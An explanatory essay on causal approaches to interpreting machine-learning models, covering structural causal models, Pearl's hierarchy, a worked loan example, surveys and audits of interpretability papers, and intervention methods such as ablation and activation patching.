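# Causal methods for explaining machine-learning models: how they are grouped and what each group can establish

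## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. For example, a bank's model may take in an applicant's salary and savings and return "approve" or "refuse". A language model takes in text and returns more text. Such functions are often too large for anyone to understand by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to work out why a model gives its outputs.

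*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) surveys interpretability methods that address causal questions and sorts them into four categories: model components, counterfactual explanations, causal fairness, and the verification of causal relationships in data. In one of its examples, a system rejects a credit application, and the causal questions are whether the applicant's race or gender caused the rejection and whether the system would have made the same decision if those features had been different.

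Answering such questions requires a language that gives "cause" an exact meaning. Much of this literature uses structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. They are one of three main frameworks for causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that causal inference always requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze correlations.

### Structural causal models

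A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes and unobserved background factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a full definition that also includes a probability distribution over the background factors, to represent variation among people or cases in the population. Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program. It sets the variable on the left using the values on the right, so changing that variable directly does not affect those values.

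Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Slightly adapted, it goes like this. Let S be a person's annual salary in dollars and B the person's savings, with

B = 0.3S + U.

People in this world put aside 30 per cent of their salary, and U collects everything else that moves their savings up or down: thrift, luck, a generous aunt. A bank approves a loan if

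S + 5B ≥ 225,000.

An applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank. Thirty per cent of the salary is 22,500, so this applicant's U is 2,500. The score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, and the bank refuses the loan.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Here, arrows run from salary to savings and from both salary and savings to the decision. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not by how much. Savings are a mediator, a variable through which another variable has some of its effect. An extra dollar of salary adds one point to the score directly and another 1.5 points through savings.

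An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and removes the arrows that point into X. Suppose a relative tops up the applicant's account to 40,000. The savings equation is replaced by B = 40,000, and the salary stays at 75,000 because savings don't affect it. Observing a balance is different, because a large balance is evidence of a large salary. If a clerk finds someone in the bank's files with 40,000 in savings, that person very likely earns well over 100,000, since few people's U is far from zero.

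Two variables can also be associated because they share a cause, called a confounder, even when neither affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which someone rolls two dice and reveals only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one and the difference must be 0, which happens in one roll in six overall. But if the person falsely reports a sum of 2, the difference between the dice doesn't change.

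### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels.

| Level | Form | A question about salary and savings |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y ∣ x) | How much do people who earn 80,000 have in savings? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y ∣ do(x)) | How much would people have if someone set every salary to 80,000? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | This applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000. How much would the same person have had on 80,000? |

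In the last row, yₓ stands for the value that Y would have taken had X been x, and the symbols after the bar record what actually happened. Anyone who can answer the counterfactual questions can also answer the others, but being able to answer the others is not enough to answer the counterfactual ones. Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of predicting what would happen if a shop doubled a price. Past sales alone can't provide the answer, because customers may behave differently under the new price.

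Bareinboim and colleagues use a hypothetical drug to show how much seeing and doing can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, none of the others do, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But 25 per cent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 per cent if no one were. Resistance is the confounder because it affects who is prescribed the drug, through blood pressure, and separately affects survival.

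Experiments can also fail to answer questions about a particular case. Suppose a randomised trial finds a 50% survival rate both with and without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. No experiment can distinguish these two models, because each patient either gets the treatment or goes without. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies that they would have died anyway, and the second implies that they would have lived without it.

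Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that such gaps are the norm. For almost every structural causal model, facts at a lower level leave some questions at a higher level open. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Answering a question at one level therefore generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. But lower-level data are often enough when combined with assumptions, such as a causal graph, and much of the field studies when this is the case.

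There are exceptions in which experiments also determine all the counterfactuals, such as when Y copies X and has no background factor of its own. Such cases have probability zero among all possible models, but they are common in computer programs.

As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) recounts, the statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual statements "metaphysical", because no observation could refute some of them, and advocated stopping at interventions. His objection is serious for the patient who died, but it doesn't apply to the whole counterfactual level. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, point out that a special kind of randomised experiment can measure how people who would naturally follow one diet would have fared on another. However, no randomised experiment can measure how many people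 would reach a certain weight with the diet but not without it.

### One counterfactual, step by step

Karimi and colleagues use Pearl's three-step procedure to answer questions such as what the loan applicant's savings would have been on a salary of 80,000.

1. Abduction: work out the background factor from what actually happened. U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: intervene on the model. Set S = 80,000 and leave the savings equation alone.
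3. Prediction: run the equations with the old background factor. B = 0.3 × 80,000 + 2,500 = 26,500.

The result is a structural counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to the same case under an intervention. The answer to the interventional question is different. In Karimi and colleagues' simulation, U averages zero, so setting every salary to 80,000 would give an average balance of 24,000. This applicant saves 2,500 more than the average person on the same salary, and abduction keeps that difference in the counterfactual.

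To calculate this counterfactual, Karimi and colleagues must assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the equations can be inverted, so that a person's salary and savings allow only one value of U. The calculation also requires each person's U to stay the same when their salary changes. If each person instead had an independent draw of U for every salary level, the bank's records would look the same, and so would the results of an experiment that gave each person one salary at random. But the applicant's savings on a salary of 80,000 would then be 24,000 on average, and the 2,500 from the abduction step would not help predict them. The figure of 26,500 therefore depends on the assumption that thrifty people stay thrifty, which neither the records nor the experiment could confirm. This is an example of the hierarchy theorem.

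### The model and the world

The loan example contains two systems. One is the bank's rule, which computes a score from two numbers. The other is the world in which people earn, save and receive money from relatives. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes them by using one symbol for a person's true features and another for the inputs someone enters into the algorithm. The inputs literally cause the output, however the true features affect one another outside the computer.

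An investigator with full access to a model can experiment on it almost without limit. They can enter any salary with any balance, including pairs that no applicant ever had. A neural network is vastly bigger than the bank's rule, but the investigator can still record its internal values, overwrite some of them and run the computation again. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes this as studying a causal model in which all the variables are observed, and adds that the structure found there has, a priori, nothing to do with the structure of the world. Experiments on the world are much more limited. A bank can't assign salaries at random or rerun last year with the applicant in a better job.

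To answer a counterfactual question about what a deterministic model would have returned for another input, one can run the model on that input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) reports that everyone agrees about this, but there is disagreement about language models that pick their words partly at random. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues treat the random draws as background factors that carry over from the original run, which requires access to the sampling process. Beckers proposes treating the randomness as real, so nothing carries over and a fresh run on the new prompt gives one of the outputs that might have occurred. He grants that the other method is useful for some purposes.

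A researcher with access to a system must still decide what to measure. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and identification means showing that the available data and the stated assumptions allow only one value of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to language models that refuse some requests. If the question is whether activity in one layer of a network predicts refusal, the estimand is a correlation. Finding one shows that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer causes it, since an earlier layer might cause both that activity and the refusals. If the question is whether the layer causes refusal, the estimand is the change in refusals when someone alters the layer's activity, and the way to identify it is to alter the activity and count the refusals.

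In the world, identification usually leans harder on assumptions. Take as the estimand the distribution of savings if someone set every salary to s. If salary and savings have no common cause, the bank's records identify it: look at the people who in fact earn s. But suppose that wealthy parents both pay for the education that leads to a high salary and put money into the account. Then the records exaggerate what salary does. If the bank has also recorded family wealth W, and W is the only confounder, a standard correction is

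P(b ∣ do(s)) = Σ_w P(b ∣ s, w) P(w).

In words, we look at people on salary s within each level of family wealth, then average over the levels, weighting each by its share of the whole population. If nobody recorded family wealth, the effect may not be identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same observational data in which an intervention makes an outcome happen with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

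Whether one needs a causal model of the world depends on the estimand. For a file that shows a salary of 80,000 and savings of 25,000, the bank's rule gives a score of 205,000, and the bank refuses the loan. Calculating this requires only the rule, not assumptions about how people save. Predicting whether the applicant will get the loan after a raise to 80,000, once savings have had time to adjust, also requires an equation for how savings respond to salary. That equation puts savings at 26,500, which brings the score to 212,500. The bank still refuses, but the applicant is 12,500 points short instead of 20,000. The difference comes entirely from the savings equation, which testing the rule cannot confirm, and the forecast also assumes that the equation will continue to hold. Any advice about what the applicant should do next depends on the same assumptions.

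People easily confuse claims about a model with claims about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how this happens in business research, where a statement about how a model's prediction varies with some feature becomes, often without comment, a statement about how the outcome itself varies. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that the confusion can follow even a correct analysis of the model, when a real causal relationship inside the computation is read as a relationship in the world. A higher balance in the file raises the bank's score by simple arithmetic, but studying the rule cannot show whether building up savings makes borrowers more likely to repay a loan.

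## How surveys group the methods, and what audits of papers found

Moraffah and colleagues sorted causal methods by the question a researcher wants to answer, which may be about the model, the world, or both.

Researchers who study model components want to know how much one part of a model, such as a single filter in an image classifier, affects its predictions. Those who produce counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. Researchers who work on causal fairness ask whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different demographic group. In the last category, researchers check whether the relationships a model has learned from data are causal. The survey's summary table lists seven works on components, eleven on counterfactual explanations, four on fairness and three in the last category.

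The categories also differ in what the researcher changes and in what must be true for the conclusion to follow.

| Category | What the researcher changes | In which system | Evidence | Assumption that carries the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model components | The value of an internal part | The model | Outputs with and without the change | The altered model still works in its normal way |
| Counterfactual explanations | The input | The model | A nearby input that gives the specified output | The measure of distance captures what counts as a small change |
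| Causal fairness | The protected attribute and whatever it affects | The world, and then the model | Records of past cases, plus a causal graph | The graph is correct, and the records identify the effect |
| Verifying causal relationships | Usually nothing | The world | Patterns in a fitted model, compared with expert knowledge | The experts are right about the causes |

### Problems with the four categories

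The fourth category joins two very different kinds of work. In one, experts read an interpretable model and look for patterns that can't be causal, as doctors did with a model of pneumonia risk. In the other, researchers start with a causal estimate and make it readable. Kim and Bastani, for example, train one function to estimate how much a treatment would help each person, and then fit a simpler function that imitates it. They prove a limit on their method's error. But a readable estimate can still be wrong about causes, because if a confounder has biased the original function, the simpler one will reproduce the bias.

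Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*, treat estimating the size of an effect and finding out which variables affect which as separate problems, although three of them also worked on the 2020 survey. Researchers test a solution to the first problem by comparing the estimated effect with the true one, and a solution to the second by comparing the estimated graph with the true one.

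Fairness fits the scheme badly for a different reason, because it is a goal rather than a form of explanation. A bank could make its lending rule fair without ever telling applicants why it refused them loans. Moraffah and colleagues include fairness because they accept computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that guaranteeing it often requires an interpretable model. Some work in this category explains a disparity, for example by measuring how much of the gap between two groups' outcomes runs through a particular mediator, but this may reveal little about how the model computes its decisions.

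Studies that estimate the effect of a human concept, such as an object in a picture, could go under either components or counterfactual explanations, and the survey has examples in both.

A more serious problem is that Moraffah and colleagues' survey ranks counterfactual explanations as the highest level of explanation because counterfactuals are at the top of Pearl's hierarchy. Most methods for finding these explanations only search for a nearby input with the right output. For the loan applicant who earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in savings, a search that may change only the savings will find that the bank would approve a file with 30,000 in savings, since 75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 225,000. The search doesn't use the applicant's background factor or the equation for how people save.

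*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) warns that "counterfactual" has different meanings in causality research and explainable AI. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) says that the basic method needs few tools from causal inference. The search answers a counterfactual question about the bank's rule, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the applicant under any real-world intervention.

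Moraffah and colleagues also admit that researchers have no correct answers to check causal explanations against. The usual datasets, such as one of 1,000 German loan applicants, include neither true counterfactual explanations nor the true effects of a model's components. Researchers instead measure how many features an explanation changes, how closely the new input resembles the training data, how much several explanations differ from one another, and how long they take to compute. Good results on all of these measures don't guarantee that an explanation is right about causes.

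Cheng and colleagues describe the same shortage in causal inference generally. Researchers often work around it by inventing causal equations and generating data from them, but a method that works on such data may not work on real cases.

The shortage has different causes in the model and in the world. In a model, researchers can compute exactly what happens when they set a neuron's value to zero on a given set of inputs. But they don't agree on which change to measure, because they could also set the neuron to its average value or to its value on another input. In the world, they can't measure a treatment's effect on a particular patient.

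### Other groupings

Kaddour and colleagues group research by the machine-learning problem that causal knowledge might help to solve. Their five areas are supervised learning (especially prediction when conditions change), generating data, explanations, fairness, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This grouping treats fairness as a separate problem and, within explanations, separates the search for a nearby input from the search for the easiest actions that would get a person a better decision. The chapter on explanations covers only methods that work on any type of model and explain individual predictions, so it leaves out most research on neurons and circuits.

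The same chapter covers feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. Moraffah and colleagues mostly place such methods outside their causal categories. Many attribution methods measure how a prediction changes when some features are unknown. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, but applicants with more education tend to earn more. If the method fills in an unknown income with the incomes of people who have the same education, education can get a high score. If it instead sets education without regard to income, education gets no score, because the model ignores it.

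Kaddour and colleagues report an argument by Chen and colleagues that scores reflecting how the inputs vary together are "true to the data", that scores from setting the inputs separately are "true to the model", and that the right choice depends on the application. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's model uses the education field should set the inputs separately. A scientist who wants to learn about income and education may want scores that reflect how the two vary together, although those scores alone won't show which affects which.

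Carloni and colleagues sorted 51 peer-reviewed papers by how they relate causality to explanation. Some papers criticise current explanations for ignoring causes, some use explanations to suggest causal hypotheses, and others use causal tools to build better explanations. Carloni and colleagues prefer the last approach. Only three papers openly supported using explanations to suggest causal hypotheses.

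One of those three, by Zednik and Boelsen, compares a bank with a clinic. The bank's model makes the decision, so if doubling the income in an applicant's file changes the output, it changes the decision too. The clinic's model estimates a patient's risk of diabetes. If entering a lower weight reduces the estimate, doctors have a hypothesis to test, but losing weight may not reduce the patient's real risk.

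A counterfactual explanation can be right about a bank's model and still lead to a second refusal if nobody checks what else would change in the applicant's life. Kaddour and colleagues describe an applicant who is told to earn more and does so by changing jobs. This resets their years of employment to zero, and the model refuses them again. Carloni and colleagues' claim, in their account of this comparison, that counterfactual explanations are perfect guides to causal inference in the bank's case is therefore too strong.

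Sorting papers by their attitude to causality reveals such disagreements but shows little about what evidence a method needs. Carloni and colleagues also left out preprints and searched only for papers that mention "explainable AI" or a close variant. They probably missed much of the research on the insides of neural networks, which is more often called interpretability.

### Is the true causal model necessary and sufficient?

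Amir-Hossein Karimi, the lead author of *Algorithmic Recourse*, groups explanations by their subject. In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026), Karimi lists six questions, two of each kind:

- "What" questions are about the data: what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them?
- "How" questions are about the model: how does it turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
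- "Why" questions are about a decision: why did the model make it, and why would it have been different for another input?

This grouping is useful because researchers who use it must say what they are explaining. But it has no separate place for fairness, which can involve all six questions. Karimi also matches "what" with association, "how" with intervention and "why" with counterfactuals, and the match is sometimes poor. For example, "What factors generate the data?" is a causal question, yet Karimi notes that "what" questions can't be used to distinguish between Markov equivalent models, whose causal graphs imply the same conditional independences. On this reading, the question could have the same answer whether salary affects savings or savings affect salary.

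Karimi then offers two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured confounders. The proof uses the fact that such a model determines what the data look like, what any intervention would do and what would have happened in a particular case. But Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true model predicts, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition. Karimi defends the theorem as setting an ideal, much as statisticians study the best possible classifier, which they can rarely build but try to approximate.

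The other theorem is about necessity. Any model that differs from the true one in at least one equation, or in the distribution of its background factors, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof relies on the assumption that any two different models give different answers to at least one of these questions. The theorem follows almost immediately, because the true model's answers are correct by definition.

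The assumption can also fail. Suppose we measure the background factor U in cents instead of dollars, so that the savings equation becomes B = 0.3S + U/100. This changes both the equation and the distribution of U, but every question about salaries, savings and loans still has the same answer. Karimi could fix this by counting such models as the same. More importantly, the theorem applies only to someone who wants all six answers, so it doesn't show that a person with one question needs the whole model.

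Someone with a question only about the model seems to need just the computation graph, which records how each value inside the model depends on earlier ones, and not a causal model of the world. Parts of Karimi's paper support this objection. Karimi assigns "how" questions to the model's own structural causal model and describes research on the internal mechanisms of networks as exact causal discovery on the computation graph.

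But the theorems refer to a single causal model of the process that generated the data. Karimi argues that "how" questions require this causal model because records of inputs and outputs could be misleading due to confounding or reverse causation. An investigator who can run the machine-learning model can choose its inputs and doesn't have to rely on such records, so the objection succeeds against the theorem as stated.

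One could defend the theorem by taking "the true causal model" to mean the causal model of whichever system the question is about. For a neural network, this is essentially its code and weights, which developers already have, yet they still find their networks hard to understand. Karimi accepts that nobody can follow billions of low-level values, and that even a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into human concepts. So the true model may contain all the answers and still not be a sufficient explanation for a person.

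The theorems are of little help in deciding how much causal knowledge a particular question requires. Karimi gives more guidance in a less formal discussion, accepting that correlations may be enough for finding patterns or biases and recommending approximate causal models for high-stakes decisions.

### Sorting claims by causal level

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to compare what researchers claim with what their methods can show. In their example about refusal, changing one layer's activity in an experiment changes how often the model refuses requests. This is evidence that the layer affects refusal, but it doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

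The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. The answer applies to that run, and other prompts may need a different change.

Joshi and colleagues make similar comparisons for several common methods.

| Method | What the evidence shows | A claim that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: a simple classifier trained on a model's activations | The activations contain information about a concept | The model uses the concept |
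| Sparse autoencoder: a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features | A few features at a time can reproduce the activations | The features are the model's one true set of concepts |
| Automatic description of a feature | The description predicts when the feature is active in new text | The feature stands for the concept described |
| Circuit discovery | Disabling the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | This is the circuit behind the behaviour |
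| Steering: adding a chosen direction to the activations | A larger addition shifts the output further | The direction is the model's own variable for the concept |

This is clearly better than sorting by topic, because a single topic can include both correlations and experiments. The topic "model components", for example, includes both probes, which find correlations, and experiments that disable a circuit.

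However, the levels don't separate questions about the model from questions about the world, and this matters most at the top level, which covers counterfactuals. If a network is deterministic, a researcher can see what would have happened by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed, although Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. It is much harder to show that no other circuit could do the same job, or that a result holds for prompts nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues place claims of uniqueness at the counterfactual level, but rerunning one prompt can't settle them because they are about every possible circuit. They need a wider search as well as the right kind of experiment.

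### Two audits of published papers

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned a causal level to the method behind each claim and, separately, to the claim's wording. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had wording that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. The gap was one level for 41.1 per cent of the claims and two levels for 12.4 per cent. Such wording was about as common in abstracts as in the rest of the papers.

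These figures depend heavily on how the audit interpreted a few verbs. It put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, although researchers often use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. It also treated "may encode" as if it were "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional wording, the share fell to 47.0 per cent.

The models agreed only moderately about the gaps, scoring 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They were also trained on overlapping text, so they might share mistakes. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84 per cent needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against using the audit as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable, since it measured only how well the wording matched the type of method.

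Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked instead for the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal conclusion. In activation patching, for example, a researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation from another run. If the output changes, the researcher may conclude that the component normally produces the behaviour. That conclusion assumes that the replacement didn't switch on a usually inactive pathway.

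Lin and Liu chose ten papers from four areas: circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. A single coder read them and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any explicitly. None had a test designed to falsify its causal claim, although three examined how sensitive their conclusions were.

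The coder judged that five papers used a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of an argument for the causal claim, and that three more did so in part. The only two papers that clearly separated the measure from the argument were about the failures of existing methods.

An unstated assumption can be false. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the method recovers a single true set of features.

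Lin and Liu had two coders independently review a second sample of 30 papers, and again neither found a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, area, venue and year. An abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has such a section, so this result adds very little to the first audit. Lin and Liu nevertheless call the absence of these sections a robust finding.

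Agreement was also low on the coders' other judgements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a measure of success in place of an argument. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as making this substitution, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. Another coder who went through the records agreed with the earlier codes on disclosure barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.08). Lin and Liu suggest that low agreement supports their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to recognise. But low agreement could also come from vague coding rules, or from asking people to judge a paper by its abstract.

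The audit of ten papers is better evidence, since the coder looked at the main text. But Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the results can't show how common the problem is across the field. Requiring a separate section is also a demanding test, because authors can state an assumption elsewhere. Lin and Liu want any paper with a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. They say this proposal doesn't depend on how common the omission is.

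Lin and Liu use the example of a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on a circuit that helps the language model GPT-2 work out who receives something in a sentence. Under the proposed rule, Wang and colleagues would have had to state and test two assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, and that patching doesn't activate others. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections reporting such assumptions and tests could become a formality, and want reviewers to check that they have real content.

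## Experiments on single components of a model

Wang and colleagues worked out their GPT-2 circuit by altering parts of the network and recording how its output changed. Such experiments treat the network as a structural causal model whose equations researchers already know. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small example:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations (values the network computes between input and output), and Y is the output. Nothing inside this network is random, so the input is the only background factor. To find the effect of do(H₁ = h), a researcher sets H₁ to h and runs the rest of the network.

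*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network has an enormous number of parameters, hardly any of which have an obvious meaning. Researchers must therefore choose which component to alter, what value to give it and how to measure the result, and these choices can change the conclusion.

### Average effects and image generators

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, defined the average causal effect of a neuron on the output y as

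ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y ∣ do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

The first term is the average output when researchers set input neuron i to α and let the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the mean of this average over every value in the neuron's range, with equal weight on each. Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the hidden neurons from the equations by substitution.

If salaries range from 20,000 to 120,000, the average salary in the baseline is 70,000. Under the bank's rule, S + 5B, a salary of 80,000 then has an average causal effect of 10,000 points. Savings contribute equally to both terms and cancel out, because the method assumes that inputs don't affect one another, although they may share a hidden cause. In the loan example, however, an extra 10,000 of salary would add another 15,000 points through savings. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural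 Networks* (2023) splits the average effect into a direct part, which here would be 10,000, and an indirect part, which would be 15,000 and is the only part that depends on how people save.

An input can help determine the correct label without affecting a network's predictions, as one of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests shows. They trained a small network on artificial sequences in which the first three entries determined the correct label. Their method gave the third entry no effect. When they replaced that entry with random values in a million sequences, no predictions changed, whereas replacing the first entry changed 1,956. The method was therefore right about the network, which was 98.94 per cent accurate without using the third entry.

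Average effects can also hide part of a network's causal structure, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. For example, let y = ab, where a and b are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The average output is zero whatever the value of a, so a has an average causal effect of zero, even though changing its sign always changes the sign of the output.

Early experiments on hidden components often used image generators. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into pictures. They first looked for units whose activity matched the position of some object, such as a tree. A match is only a correlation, so they then forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. They defined the units' average causal effect as

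δ = E[s(image with units on)] − E[s(image with units off)],

where s measures how much of the object a separate image-recognition model finds. Both settings are artificial, so δ isn't the effect of removing the units from a normal image.

Bau and colleagues studied a model that generates images of conference rooms. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer could remove most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. They also found 20 units that produced visual flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

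A unit's effect also depended on the surrounding image. Switching on the "door" units added a door of a suitable size and style to a building, but had no effect in the sky. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), researchers switched off tree units, and the generator filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. The measured effect of an intervention therefore includes the response of the rest of the network.

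### Direct and indirect effects

In the loan example, savings are a mediator between salary and the decision. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of language models as mediators too in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. A series of layers updates these numbers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability.

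Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. This is the total effect of the change, and there are two ways to find out how much of it involves a particular neuron:

- For the direct effect, change "nurse" to "man" but hold the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". Any remaining change in the ratio has bypassed the neuron.
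- For the indirect effect, keep "nurse" but give the neuron the value it would have had for "man". Any change in the ratio has come through the neuron.

Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, because they need not do so in a nonlinear model.

They also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, altering 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as altering all of them. The other 134 heads were not necessarily inactive, because many heads reduced the effect and could have offset others that increased it.

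### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching measures indirect effects by copying activations between runs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

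1. Clean run: give the model the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Corrupted run: add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Later layers then respond to the restored value.

The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

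Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, the most for any single token and layer. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

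Many researchers report results as a share of the total effect. Suppose a model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer should be "John". The measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If this difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the patch has restored

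(2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70 per cent

of the effect. This doesn't mean that the component does 70 per cent of the work. Another component might also restore 70 per cent, because the shares need not add up to 100.

The share also depends on the measure. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, these logit differences give "Mary" probabilities of 98.2, 26.9 and 92.4 per cent. By this measure, the same patch restores 92 per cent of the lost probability. Asiaee's formula also counts shares below zero as zero and shares above one as one. This simplifies the statistics but hides patches that make the result worse or overshoot the clean run.

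A reported share is usually an average over a sample of prompts, and Asiaee points out that researchers often give no margin of error. Under his simplest formula, a researcher needs 738 tests to estimate the average to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The formula applies only if the number of tests is chosen in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin.

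### What to put in a component's place

Researchers can remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that these can be very different interventions.

They studied how models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, where the neuron carries no information about which statement the model has read. Ahmad and colleagues measure any replacement value v by its "dose",

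λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one, here −4. The original activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's activation −1. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, the usual replacements compare as follows.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What would the model do if the neuron output nothing at all? | −2 |
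| Average (5) | What would it do if the neuron gave its usual output whatever the statement? | 0.5 |
| Activation on the false partner (2) | What would it do if the neuron responded as it does to that statement? | −1 |

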